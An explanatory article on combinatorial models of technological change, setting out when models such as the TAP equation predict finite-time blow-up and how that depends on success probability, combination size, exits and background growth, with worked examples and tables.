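# Combinatorial models of technological change: when they predict runaway growth, and how far that depends on how often combinations succeed

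## What does it mean for technology to grow by combination?

Combinatorial models of technological change treat each new good, tool or idea as a combination of things that already exist. A new good that works can be used in further combinations, so the more goods there are, the more can be created. Economists and complexity scientists use these models to explain why technology changed very slowly for most of human history and then very quickly. Under some assumptions, the number of goods in the models becomes infinite at a finite date. Whether this happens depends largely on how often combinations succeed.

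*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) describes the airplane as a combination of a glider and an internal combustion engine. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) lists more ingredients for Gutenberg's printing press: movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press.

Combining two technologies can take a lot of engineering, as the laser printer shows. In 1972 the engineer Gary Starkweather wanted to print images from a computer, and one possible method was to "paint" them with a laser on the drum of a Xerox copier. According to the economist W. Brian Arthur (2016), Starkweather then had to modulate the laser and move the beam very fast, which required a mirror whose facets had to line up. A combinatorial model treats all this as one successful pairing of laser and copier, and represents the engineering only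 by the probability that the pairing works.

### From Schumpeter to the adjacent possible

The idea dates back at least to 1911, when Joseph Schumpeter published *The Theory of Economic Development* in German. He defined production as combining "materials and forces within our reach" and economic development as carrying out new combinations. These included new goods, production methods, markets, sources of supply and ways to organise an industry. He excluded small continuous adjustments, on the grounds that adding more mail coaches never produces a railway. The growth models start from a count of the possible combinations, which Schumpeter did not make.

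In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built combination into a mathematical model of economic growth. He compared producing ideas to crossing existing plant varieties at an agricultural research station to get better ones, and argued that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to process potential ideas into usable form.

Arthur's 2009 essay *Where Darwin doesn't fit* stresses the feedback by which new combinations become components of later ones. The Global Positioning System combines satellites, computing chips, radio receivers, transmitters and atomic clocks, each of which was once a new combination itself. Arthur and a colleague, Wolfgang Polak, also simulated the process on a computer. They started with one primitive logic circuit, let the program wire copies together at random, and gave it a list of useful functions. Any circuit that performed a function on the list became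 a building block for later rounds. Most random combinations performed none of them. Some elementary circuits appeared after a few hundred steps, and after about a quarter of a million the program had produced an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler functions from the list, the complex circuits never emerged. Because they chose the list themselves, the result doesn't indicate how often real inventions succeed. It does show that success can depend on which intermediate goods people find worth keeping, as well as on how many goods there are.

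The biologist Stuart Kauffman supplied the vocabulary that many of the later models use. In *Kauffman's Law* (2004), he defined the "adjacent possible" in chemistry as the set of new molecules that existing molecules can produce, and suggested that technology has an adjacent possible too. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes it more generally as everything one step away from what exists, with boundaries that grow as people explore them. Nobody can list its contents very far ahead. In *The Adjacent Possible* (2003), Kauffman remarked that the Romans had machines for throwing heavy rocks but no idea of a cruise missile. A model can still count combinations if it doesn't have to identify which ones will work. The TAP equation (for "theory of the adjacent possible") does this by adding up the successful combinations of every size.

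### Why the counting matters

Let M be the stock of goods, meaning the number of distinct goods available to combine. Each good can pair with M − 1 others, but M(M − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are M(M − 1)/2 pairs. A combination of any size either includes or excludes each good, so there are 2^M combinations, counting the empty set and the M single goods, which hardly matter once M is large. Ten goods make 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations of any size. A hundred goods make 4,950 pairs and about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations. With 266 goods, the number of combinations passes 10^80, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

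The growth rate depends on the number of pairs per good, which is (M − 1)/2 for a stock of M goods. This ratio rises from 4.5 with 10 goods to almost 500 with 1,000. If a fixed share of pairs succeeds, each existing good leads to more new ones as the stock grows, and the percentage growth rate rises. By contrast, an animal population with plenty of food grows at a roughly constant percentage rate, because each animal has about the same number of offspring however large the population is.

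Most combinations are useless. Jones recounts that the economist George Akerlof, at an early seminar on these huge counts, asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. The models therefore need a success probability, which for pairs is p, the chance that a given pair yields a useful new good.

The economist Matt Clancy has a worked example. Start with 100 ideas and suppose that 1% of untried pairs turn out to be useful. The 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas, so the stock rises to 149. Those 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, but inventors have already tried 4,950 of them. The remaining 6,076 yield about 61 more ideas and bring the stock to 210. Since every pair gets exactly one test, there is a shortcut for later rounds:

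next stock = 100 + 1% × M(M − 1)/2

where M is the stock at the start of the round. Carrying the sum forward gives about 319, 607, 1,939 and 18,889 ideas, and then nearly 1.8 million in the seventh round. The growth rate actually dips at first, from 49% to 41%, because the opening round has the whole backlog of pairs to work through. After that it goes to 52%, 90%, 219% and 874%. Nothing about the inventors or the success probability has changed along the way.

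The example assumes that somebody tests about 177 million untried pairs in the seventh round alone. At that scale, Weitzman's limit on processing would restrict how many pairs get tested. The example also tests each pair only once, whereas in many other models p is the chance of success per period, so a pair that failed last year can succeed this year.

### Linear, exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

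The models distinguish between kinds of growth that people often call "exponential" whenever they are fast. Linear growth adds the same amount each period, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising without limit. Hyperbolic growth is a form of super-exponential growth that follows a curve such as 1/(t* − t), which goes to infinity at the date t*. In the table, every column starts at 100 and grows by about 10% in the first period.

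| Period | Linear (+10 each period) | Exponential (+10% each period) | Super-exponential (+10%, +12%, +14% and so on) | Hyperbolic (1,000/(10 − t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 123 | 125 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 163 | 167 |
| 6 | 160 | 177 | 231 | 250 |
| 8 | 180 | 214 | 349 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 236 | 440 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 563 | infinite |

The last two columns differ by only about 2% in period 4, too little to detect in rough historical data, but in period 10 one of them is infinite.

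Blow-up, or a finite-time singularity, means that a quantity in a model becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the last column. This is a stronger condition than growing without limit. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, point out that an ordinary birth process, in which each item produces new items at a constant rate, tends to infinity but does not blow up. Clancy's example does not blow up either, because although its growth rate soars, the stock is still finite after any given number of rounds.

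Takeoff is a looser term for a sustained rise in the growth rate after a long slow period, with or without blow-up. Steel and colleagues sketch the history that the models are meant to match: perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago, several hundred by the time of Cro-Magnon people, thousands in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago and billions of "tools" today. These are order-of-magnitude figures not based on any census, but the long flat stretch would still appear even if they were far off. In *Explaining Technology* (2023), Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues date the explosion to about 250 years ago and identify it with the Industrial Revolution.

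The best-known predicted blow-up date, Friday, 13 November 2026, has just passed. It comes from a hyperbolic curve that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted in 1960 to 24 historical estimates of world population. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the curve's doubling time as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The doubling time shrinks because, on a curve of the form 1/(t* − t), each doubling takes half of the time remaining before t*, the blow-up date. According to Shendruk, the formula held up until the 1990s. But Koppl and colleagues note that the population growth rate had been falling since about 1970, so the totals kept fitting the curve for some two decades after the growth rate had stopped rising with population, as the curve requires.

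Von Foerster was partly joking. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold population in check. Blow-up is likewise best read as a property of an equation. The equation must stop describing the world at some point before t*, but we can't tell from the blow-up how long before.

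### Goods, value and output

In Clancy's example, the combinatorial explosion is in the number of ideas. Whether people become much better off and what happens to gross domestic product (GDP) are separate questions.

The number of goods, M, gives every good the same weight, so a new corkscrew adds as much to it as penicillin did. Value is how much better a new good is than what people had before. Jones takes the strict view that people use only the best recipe they have found, in which case inferior recipes add nothing, however many or ingenious they are. Output is what the economy produces in a year. It depends on labour and capital as well as technology, and new goods often displace old ones. Steel and colleagues mention the carriages, buggies and harness shops that declined when the car arrived.

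Koppl and colleagues tie the three together by assumption. They count only "value-enhancing" goods, on the argument that people will not generally make a new good unless it displaces something worth less, so that each addition to M raises GDP. That settles the direction of the effect and says little about its size. For the size they write output as

Y = M × K^β × L^(1−β)

where K is capital, L is labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. With capital and labour fixed, twice as many goods means twice the output. This is a strong assumption, and much of the model's fit to economic history rests on it. Suppose instead that output rose with the logarithm of M. Then the jump from 1,939 to 18,889 ideas in Clancy's sixth round, nearly a tenfold increase, would raise output by about 30%.

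Total output can grow without raising output per person. Koppl and colleagues argue that before the Industrial Revolution, extra output mostly supported a larger population, leaving average incomes roughly unchanged. On their account, incomes rose only when technology began to grow faster than the population.

### Four ways that success can vary

Clancy's example assumes that every pair has a 1% chance of success at every date. The models relax this assumption in different ways, so their predictions differ.

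One pair of technologies in a hundred may combine successfully, or one in a million. In models that include combinations of every size, an overall success rate, P, scales the chance of success for every size by the same factor.

The chance of success can also fall as combinations get larger, since it is presumably harder to make five things work together than two. Steel and colleagues model this by giving a combination of i goods a success probability of Pα^i, where α is the size penalty. If α is 0.01, each extra good makes success a hundred times less likely. Koppl and colleagues rule out combinations of more than four goods. The size penalty and the number of possible combinations have opposing effects, because a large stock of goods allows vastly more big combinations than small ones.

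The chance of success may also fall as goods accumulate, even for combinations of the same size. Inventors may find the easy pairs first, or a growing share of the possible pairs may be useless. A convenient way to model this is to make p, the chance of success, proportional to M^(−θ), where M is the number of goods and θ is the decline exponent. At θ = 0 the chance stays constant, and at θ = 1 it halves whenever the number of goods doubles. Better tools for finding good combinations would tend to raise the chance of success.

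The last source of variation is the spread of value among the combinations that succeed. The tail of this distribution matters most, because it determines how quickly very valuable combinations become rare. With a Pareto tail, doubling the required value always cuts the share of combinations that reach it by the same factor. With a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution, this factor grows as the required value rises, and improving slightly on the best existing combination may take an enormous number of new ones.

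## When does growth by combination run to infinity in finite time?

The simplest combinatorial model uses only pairs, of which there are M(M − 1)/2, or close to M²/2 once M is large. If each pair yields a new good with probability p per period, the stock gains about (p/2)M² goods per period. In continuous time, this becomes a differential equation:

dM/dt = (p/2)M²

The solution is easiest to see through 1/M. Its rate of change is −(1/M²) × dM/dt, which comes to −p/2 whatever the size of the stock. So 1/M falls in a straight line from 1/M0 and hits zero after 2/(pM0) periods. At that moment M is infinite:

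M = (2/p)/(t* − t), where t* = 2/(pM0)

With 100 goods and a success probability of 1 in 10,000, the stock starts out growing at 0.5% per period and becomes infinite at period 200. It reaches 200 goods at period 100, 400 at period 150 and 800 at period 175. Exponential growth at the initial rate would have multiplied the stock by only about 2.7 by period 200. In this model, the number of periods until the stock becomes infinite always equals one divided by the initial growth rate.

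### Combinations of every size

The TAP equation extends the count from pairs to every possible combination, and it also lets goods disappear. With the overall success rate P, the size penalty α and the exit rate μ, it reads:

next stock = (1 − μ)M + P × [αM + α² × M(M − 1)/2 + α³ × M(M − 1)(M − 2)/6 + … + α^M]

The first term, (1 − μ)M, is the part of the stock that survives the period. Inside the square brackets, αM covers goods that people improve without combining them with anything else. Koppl and colleagues give the example of changes to Paleolithic hand axes. The next term multiplies the number of pairs by their relative chance of success, and the one after does the same for triples. The last term covers the single combination of every good in the economy.

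Some versions leave out the single-good term, though Koppl and colleagues keep it. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2023) starts the sum with pairs so that the equation doesn't duplicate existing goods.

By the binomial theorem, the bracket equals (1 + α)^M − 1. As the number of goods grows, larger combinations supply a greater share of the new ones. Suppose P = 1 and α = 0.01. With 10 goods, the equation predicts about 0.105 new goods per period. Single-good improvements supply 0.1 of these, and pairs supply almost all the rest. With 1,000 goods, it predicts about 21,000 new goods per period. Single goods supply 10 of them, pairs 50, triples 166 and combinations of four 414. Larger combinations supply the other 97%, despite the size penalty.

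### A test for blow-up

Suppose the stock grows at a rate f(M) that depends only on its current size. Near size M, adding a small amount dM takes a time of dM/f(M). The time needed to get all the way to infinity is the sum of these small intervals:

t* = ∫ dM/f(M), taken from M0 to infinity

If this integral is finite, the stock blows up, and the integral's value is the blow-up date. If the integral is infinite, the stock never blows up, although it may still grow without limit. Mathematicians call this an Osgood-type condition. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states it as an if-and-only-if condition, provided that f stays positive from M0 upwards.

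Adding up the doubling times shows whether the integral is finite. Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time. In the pair model each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the example above reaches infinity in 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 periods.

In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) make f(M) proportional to M^(1+z), which gives exponential growth when z is 0, the pair model when z is 1, and blow-up in finite time whenever z is above 0. Their formula for the blow-up date works out as 1/(z × initial growth rate). With an initial rate of 0.5% per period, blow-up comes at period 200 if z is 1 and at period 200,000 if z is 0.001. The test therefore shows whether blow-up happens in finite time, but not how soon.

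### Goods that arrive at random

Real inventions come one at a time and at irregular intervals. Steel and colleagues therefore rebuilt the TAP equation as a random process in continuous time. When there are n goods, new ones arrive at an average rate λ_n, the birth rate, which adds up the success rates of all the combinations that n goods allow. The average wait for the next good is 1/λ_n. If nothing exits, the expected time to infinity is the sum of all these waits:

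E[T] = 1/λ_n added up over n = M0, M0 + 1, M0 + 2 and so on

This is the earlier test with a sum in place of the integral. In any process where items arrive but never leave, an explosion is certain exactly when the sum is finite. This standard result appears in *Balls-in-bins models with asymmetric feedback and reflection* (2022).

If only pairs can combine, the average waits for each new good add up to 2/(p(M0 − 1)). Starting with 100 goods and a success probability of 1 in 10,000, the total is 202 periods, compared with 200 in the smooth version. The first new good takes about two periods on average. Once there are 1,000 goods, the next takes about a fiftieth of a period, and once there are 10,000, it takes about a five-thousandth. The waits shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.

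Population geneticists use the same sum in reverse. In the Kingman coalescent, a standard model of ancestry, any two lineages merge at a fixed rate as one traces them back in time. Steel and colleagues note that the time for infinitely many lineages to merge into one has the same distribution as the time for a stock of goods that combine only in pairs to grow from two goods to infinity.

Their worked example for combinations of every size starts with 10 goods and sets P to 1 and α to 0.01. The expected time to explosion is 241.7 periods, with a standard deviation of about 12. On average, the stock takes roughly 195 periods to grow from 10 goods to 100, and only 47 more to go from 100 to infinity. Because most of the time passes while the stock is small, capping the size of combinations has little effect on the date. When Steel and colleagues simulated the process with a cap of four, the stock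 passed 5,000 goods after about 250 periods on average.

The sum also explains why any positive success rate for combinations of two or more is enough. If pairs succeed at some fixed rate, λ_n grows at least as fast as n², so the waits shrink at least as fast as 1/n² and have a finite sum. If only triples or larger combinations succeed, the waits shrink faster still. Cutting P to a millionth of its value makes every wait, and therefore the total, a million times longer, but the total is still finite. The only other requirement is a starting stock that allows at least one combination to succeed, so two goods are not enough if only triples work.

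Koppl and colleagues use this result to argue that even a very low success rate brings takeoff with probability one. The mathematics is sound, but the result is weaker than it seems. With 100 goods and a success probability of one in a trillion per year, the pair model blows up after 20 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. The result also depends on the success probability staying fixed while the stock grows from dozens of goods to billions.

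### Exit and ageing

Exits prevent runaway growth only if the stock of goods starts small enough. In the pair model with exits, a stock of M goods gains (p/2)M² goods per period and loses μM, so gains and losses balance at M = 2μ/p. A stock below that size shrinks towards zero. A larger one keeps growing, because gains rise with the square of the stock and losses only in proportion to it. If p is 1 in 10,000 and 1% of goods exit each period, the threshold is 200 goods.

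With random arrivals there is no sharp threshold, because a lucky run can save a small stock and an unlucky run can wipe out a larger one. Steel and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the stock either dies out or explodes. It cannot settle at a steady level or grow indefinitely without exploding.

Ageing can prevent blow-up where a constant exit rate can't. Solé and colleagues considered inventions that remain in the stock but become less likely to serve as components as newer ones accumulate. If their usefulness falls exponentially, inventors in effect work only with the latest batch, whose size is roughly fixed. New inventions then arrive at a steady rate and growth becomes linear, though it looks hyperbolic at first. If usefulness falls as a power law, old inventions remain somewhat useful, and blow-up is still possible if the decline is slow enough. Age in this model depends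 on the number of newer inventions, not on years, so faster invention makes components obsolete faster. This slows growth much more than losing 1% of goods a year.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Growth can keep accelerating forever without blowing up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes this point about AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any process that feeds on its own output. Ord's main example is

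dM/dt = M log M

The percentage growth rate is log M, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the stock does not reach infinity in finite time, because the integral of 1/(M log M) is infinite. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but the doubling times shrink only roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and that series has no finite sum. The stock follows a double exponential, M0 raised to the power e^t.

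Suppose three models each start with 100 goods and an initial growth rate of 0.5% per period. After 200 periods, when the pair model has already become infinite, M log M growth has reached about 305 goods and exponential growth 272. After 1,000 periods, the figures are about 840,000 and 15,000. M log M growth would mean that the number of successful new pairings per good rises with the logarithm of the stock of goods, instead of in proportion to the stock.

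Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* uses "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that rises without bound and "Type II" for infinite output in finite time. Ord objects that a common way of modelling AI progress hides the difference. If f(M) has to be a power of M, every super-exponential case reaches infinity in finite time, which leaves out growth that is Type I but not Type II. In continuous time, only a narrow range of functions produces such growth. The range includes M log M and M log M multiplied by log log M, but not M(log M)², which reaches infinity in finite time.

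This makes an approaching blow-up hard to detect. If something grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the pattern continues, it grows like e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite. Because the integral runs to infinity, one cannot tell from any finite stretch of data whether it converges without assuming a form for f, as Ord points out.

Cortês and colleagues describe a case that invites the opposite mistake, taking growth to be exponential when it will later explode. In one variant of the TAP equation, they let single goods give rise to new ones at a rate of 1% per step and gave combinations a one-in-a-million chance of success. The stock grows almost exactly exponentially for about 210 steps, with essentially no sign of what follows. Then, at around 17 goods, the combinations overtake the single-good term and the stock explodes.

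### Pairs and all sizes blow up differently

Two models can reach infinity on the same date and still predict very different amounts of technology before then. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) works this out for the continuous version of the TAP equation. The stock of goods grows hyperbolically if only pairs combine, but if combinations of every size can succeed, the number of new goods per period grows hyperbolically instead.

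The reason lies in what one extra good does. When all sizes count and M is large, the rate of invention is close to P(1 + α)^M, so each new good multiplies the rate by 1 + α. With α at 0.01, every new good makes invention 1% faster. The rate of invention therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to itself. That is the pair equation again, with the rate of invention in the place of M. The stock only has to add up, and it follows

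M = (1/β) × log(1/(t* − t)) + a constant

where β is the natural logarithm of 1 + α. A logarithm does go to infinity as t approaches t*, but extremely slowly.

Both models in the table start with 100 goods, add half a good per period at first, and reach infinity at period 200. In the all-sizes model, α is about 0.01.

| Period | Stock, pairs only | New goods per period, pairs only | Stock, all sizes | New goods per period, all sizes |
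|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 169 | 1 |
| 150 | 400 | 8 | 239 | 2 |
| 190 | 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 10 |
| 199 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 630 | 100 |
| 199.99 | 2,000,000 | 200,000,000 | 1,090 | 10,000 |
| 200 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The model that allows combinations of all sizes has far fewer goods at every date before the blow-up than the model that allows only pairs. This is because a thousand goods are enough to make invention enormously fast when all sizes are allowed, while pairs alone require a huge stock to reach the same rate. Models that cap the size of combinations fall in between. If the largest combinations have three goods, M eventually follows 1/√(t* − t), and if they have four, the square root becomes a cube root.

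The difference matters when goods are used to measure prosperity. If output is proportional to M, as Koppl and colleagues assume, one period before the blow-up output would be 200 times its starting level in the pair model and about six times in the all-sizes model. The difference also matters for data, because a hyperbolic series of new inventions per year needs a different model from a hyperbolic series of total inventions. Bellina and colleagues argue that earlier researchers confused the two kinds of series when they treated world population and a list of historical milestones as products of the same process.

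### Why fixed steps never reach infinity

The original TAP equation moves in discrete steps, so the stock of goods never becomes infinite in finite time. Each step adds a finite number of goods, and only finitely many steps come before any given date. Cortês and colleagues illustrate this with the most explosive case they can construct, in which every combination of two or more goods succeeds, nothing exits and the starting stock is 2. The stock then runs 2, 3, 7, 127 and about 10^38. From there, each step puts the previous number into an exponent, which builds a tower of exponents, but every value is still finite.

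The equation counts the same combinations again at every step, but this repetition contributes little to the explosive growth. When Cortês and colleagues removed the repeats, the sequence became 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17.

The continuous version does reach infinity, and Cortês and colleagues give a simple argument for why. Each new good at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since every old combination now has a version that includes it. If all combinations are equally likely to succeed, each wait for a new good is at most about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many goods arrive in a finite total time. In the step-by-step version, this halving stops once the waits become shorter than a step, because a good that arrives early in a step can't be used in new combinations until the next step begins.

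Cortês and colleagues regard the absence of blow-up as an artefact of dividing time into steps. Bellina and colleagues disagree, and think the blow-up appears only because continuous models smooth out a world that is really discrete. They used a stepwise model to project historical milestones past the date at which their own continuous curve blows up.

Whether growth runs to infinity in finite time depends on whether a new good can be put to use immediately, not on whether goods are discrete. In Steel and colleagues' random process, goods arrive one at a time and the stock is always a whole number, yet it still explodes. Ord isolates the time that one round of the feedback loop takes, from existing goods to new goods that can themselves be combined, and calls it the generation time.

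Ord proves that a process made up of successive rounds blows up exactly when the stock grows without limit as the rounds go by and the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time. Lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite sum, even though they too shrink towards zero. The amount gained per round hardly matters. When the total time is finite, adding a single good each round is enough for blow-up. Otherwise the stock stays finite at every finite time, even if it grows as fast as a tower of exponents from round to round.

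A shrinking doubling time is not sufficient either. If rounds have a fixed length and each brings ever larger gains, the doubling time falls towards zero but the stock stays finite at every date. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. This is hard to dispute for technology in general, since people have to learn that a new good exists, get hold of it and try it out before they can use it to make anything else.

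However, Ord's result applies only if even the fastest inventions have to wait some fixed minimum time before they can become components. In *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations*, Ichida (2026) analysed growth that depends on a weighted total of past values, with weights that fade exponentially into the past. When growth is proportional to that total raised to any power above one, the solution still blows up, however heavily it leans on the distant past, because the most recent values always carry some weight and part of the feedback is therefore immediate. A long average delay would therefore not rule out a singularity if a few inventions could become components immediately.

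Growth is still super-exponential when goods are combined in fixed rounds. In continuous time, the pair model with 100 initial goods and initial growth of 0.5% a year reaches infinity in year 200. If new goods become available for combination only once a year, the stock in year 200 is about 5,200 and growing at 26% a year. It passes a million by year 208 and reaches about 4 × 10^17 in year 210, so the continuous model is wrong about the timing by only about a decade. From then on the stock grows as a double exponential, as Ord finds for any step equation of this kind.

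Longer rounds make a bigger difference. With the same initial growth but 20 years between rounds, the stock is only about 610 in year 200 and doesn't pass a million until year 300. The continuous formula is a good approximation while the stock grows by a small percentage per round. Once it grows by 50% or 100% per round, the length of the round limits how fast the stock can accelerate, and the date t* is of little use.

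## How sensitive is the takeoff to a fixed success probability?

In the pair model without exits, the stock of goods becomes infinite after 2/(pM0) periods, where p is the success probability and M0 is the starting stock. With 100 goods at the start, this happens at period 20 if p is 1 in 1,000 and at period 40 if p is 1 in 2,000. Halving p doubles the time the stock takes to reach any given size, but does not otherwise change its path or stop it from becoming infinite. Halving M0 delays blow-up by the same amount as halving p, because the formula depends only on their product.

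The overall success rate, P, works in the same way when combinations of every size can succeed. Steel and colleagues give the expected time to explosion as

E[T] = (1/P) × [1/((1 + α)^n − 1) added up over n = M0, M0 + 1, M0 + 2 and so on]

In the formula for the expected wait, the success probability P appears only in front of the sum, so halving P doubles the wait. In the example with 10 goods and α = 0.01, lowering P from 1 to 0.5 raises the expected wait from 241.7 periods to 483.

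Chance also shifts the takeoff date, but by much less. Steel and colleagues report a standard deviation of 12.3 periods for this example, and about 11 in ten simulated runs. The 12.3 is too low, because their own variance formula gives 27.8. The waits for the first two new goods average 9.6 and 8.6 periods, and these waits alone produce a standard deviation of 12.9. Even if the standard deviation is 27.8, halving P shifts the date by almost nine standard deviations.

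Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found a similar pattern in a model of AI research where each improvement can speed up the next. Randomness in when improvements arrive makes the date of the explosion uncertain but does not affect whether it happens. They also found that forecasts never become more precise relative to the time remaining, even for someone who knows every parameter. The same is true in Steel and colleagues' example once the stock is large, where the standard deviation of the explosion date stays at about 7% of the remaining wait.

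### The size penalty

Changing α, which sets the size penalty (a lower α means a harsher penalty), has a larger effect than changing P. The table uses the same formula with 10 starting goods and P = 1.

| α | Expected wait (periods) | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | |
| 0.01 | 241.7 | 45 times longer |
| 0.001 | about 4,660 | 19 times longer |

A tenfold cut in P would make the wait exactly ten times longer, but a tenfold cut in α makes improvements to single goods ten times rarer, successful pairs a hundred times rarer and successful triples a thousand times rarer. The second cut in the table has a smaller effect than the first because growth by then depends mainly on single-good improvements, which the cut reduces least. At α = 0.001, these improvements outnumber successful pairs until the stock reaches about 2,000 goods.

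Cortês and colleagues found a milder effect, in which the wait grows roughly in proportion to the penalty. They apply the penalty differently, only to each good after the first, so making it ten times harsher makes pairs ten times rarer rather than a hundred times. They also leave out single-good improvements. The table shows some of their results for the step-by-step TAP equation without exits. They count blow-up as the first step at which the stock exceeds 10 billion.

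| Chance that a pair succeeds | Penalty for each further good | Steps from 2 goods | Steps from 10 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 85 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | none | 7,800 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 times less likely | 18 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 times less likely | 144 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times less likely | 1,392 | 216 |

Starting from 2 goods with no size penalty, cutting the success probability a hundredfold makes the wait for blow-up about 92 times as long, close to the hundredfold increase in the continuous model. Starting from 10 goods, the same cut makes the wait only five times as long, because blow-up then takes so few steps that the length of a step matters.

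The starting stock, M0, matters far more here than in the pair model. With no size penalty and a success rate of 1 in 10,000, starting with eight more goods cuts the wait from 7,800 steps to 20. In the continuous version that Bellina and colleagues solved, every extra starting good halves the wait because it doubles the number of combinations. Misestimating M0 by a few goods can therefore shift the takeoff date as much as a large error in the success rate.

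### Exit can turn a delay into a failure

If goods also fall out of use, a stock that starts below 2μ/p goods shrinks, so a lower success probability can prevent takeoff altogether. In terms of the starting stock, takeoff requires pM0/2 to be greater than the exit rate μ. When it is, the equation dM/dt = (p/2)M² − μM gives a blow-up date of

t* = −(1/μ) × ln(1 − 2μ/(pM0))

Suppose there are 100 goods, p is 0.001 and 4% of goods exit each period. The stock gains 5% and loses 4%, so it grows by 1% at first and becomes infinite after about 40 periods, twice as long as without exits. If p is half as large, the stock gains only 2.5% at first and still loses 4%. It falls to about 40 goods by period 40 and to fewer than 5 by period 100. As the stock shrinks, there are fewer pairs per good, so the percentage decline per period increases.

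| Success probability p | Blow-up without exits | Blow-up with 4% exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | period 10 | period 13 |
| 0.001 | period 20 | period 40 |
| 0.0009 | period 22 | period 55 |
| 0.00081 | period 25 | period 110 |
| 0.0008 | period 25 | never (stock stays at 100) |
| 0.0005 | period 40 | never (stock shrinks) |

Well above the threshold, exits hardly matter. Close to it, a 10% fall in p can double the wait or rule out takeoff.

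A temporary setback can also have permanent effects. In the same example, suppose p halves for 13 periods, perhaps because of a war, and then recovers fully. By then the stock has fallen from 100 goods to just under 80, the threshold when p is 0.001, so it keeps shrinking even after p recovers. Without exits, the same setback would delay blow-up by only six and a half periods.

Only a narrow range of exit rates delays takeoff for long without preventing it. Cortês and colleagues tested this with 2 starting goods and a success rate of 0.01 for combinations of every size, which gives a critical exit rate of 0.005 per step. Without exits, blow-up takes 85 steps. It takes 94 with an exit rate of 0.001, 167 with 0.004, 327 with 0.0049, 504 with 0.00499 and 686 with 0.004999. Near the threshold, the gap between gains and losses widens by a little over 1% per step, so an exit rate ten times closer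 to the threshold delays blow-up by only about 180 more steps. Cortês and colleagues conclude that the exit rate is "not a very crucial parameter", since exits either prevent blow-up or soon become negligible. That is a fair description of the curve's shape, but the exit rate can still determine whether takeoff happens at all.

### When luck decides

When arrivals and exits are random, whether the stock explodes or dies out depends partly on chance. Steel and colleagues simulated their example ten times with an exit rate of 0.01. Seven runs exploded and three died out. Until a run reached about 100 goods, either outcome was possible.

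These settings are almost exactly at the threshold. With ten goods, an average of 0.105 new goods appear per period and 0.100 disappear. The model's arrival and exit rates imply a 49% chance of dying out, so seven explosions in ten is slightly more than expected.

Halving P to 0.5 cuts the chance of an explosion from about one half to less than one in a quadrillion. Goods now exit faster than they arrive until the stock reaches about 127, so it can grow to that size from 10 only by luck. Without exits, halving P would only have doubled the wait for an explosion.

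Steel and colleagues also derived a simple upper limit on the risk of dying out. If μ is smaller than Pα, the rate at which single goods give rise to new ones, the risk is at most

(μ/(Pα))^M0

With an exit rate of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the risk of losing every good is at most 1 in 1,024 for a society that starts with 10 goods and about one in a million for one that starts with 20. These upper bounds ignore combinations of two or more goods, so the true risk is lower. A society with many goods is therefore fairly safe, but one with a handful may lose them all even if it gains goods faster than it loses them on average.

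### Background growth makes the success probability matter less

The stock may also grow for reasons unrelated to combination. People often improve a good just to fix its flaws, and Cortês and colleagues give the example of a new design for a toy spinning top. If such improvements expand the stock at a steady rate g, the pair model becomes

dM/dt = gM + (p/2)M²

and blow-up comes at

t* = (1/g) × ln(1 + 2g/(pM0))

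This is the exit formula with g in place of −μ. Improvements and exits have opposite effects on the same term, so only the difference between their rates matters, as Cortês and colleagues point out for their own model.

The success probability p now appears inside a logarithm, so when p is small, cutting it to a tenth adds about ln(10)/g periods to the wait, however long the wait already is. With background growth g of 2% a year, that is about 115 years. The table assumes 100 starting goods.

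| Success probability per year | Years to blow-up, no background growth | Years to blow-up, 2% background growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 80 |
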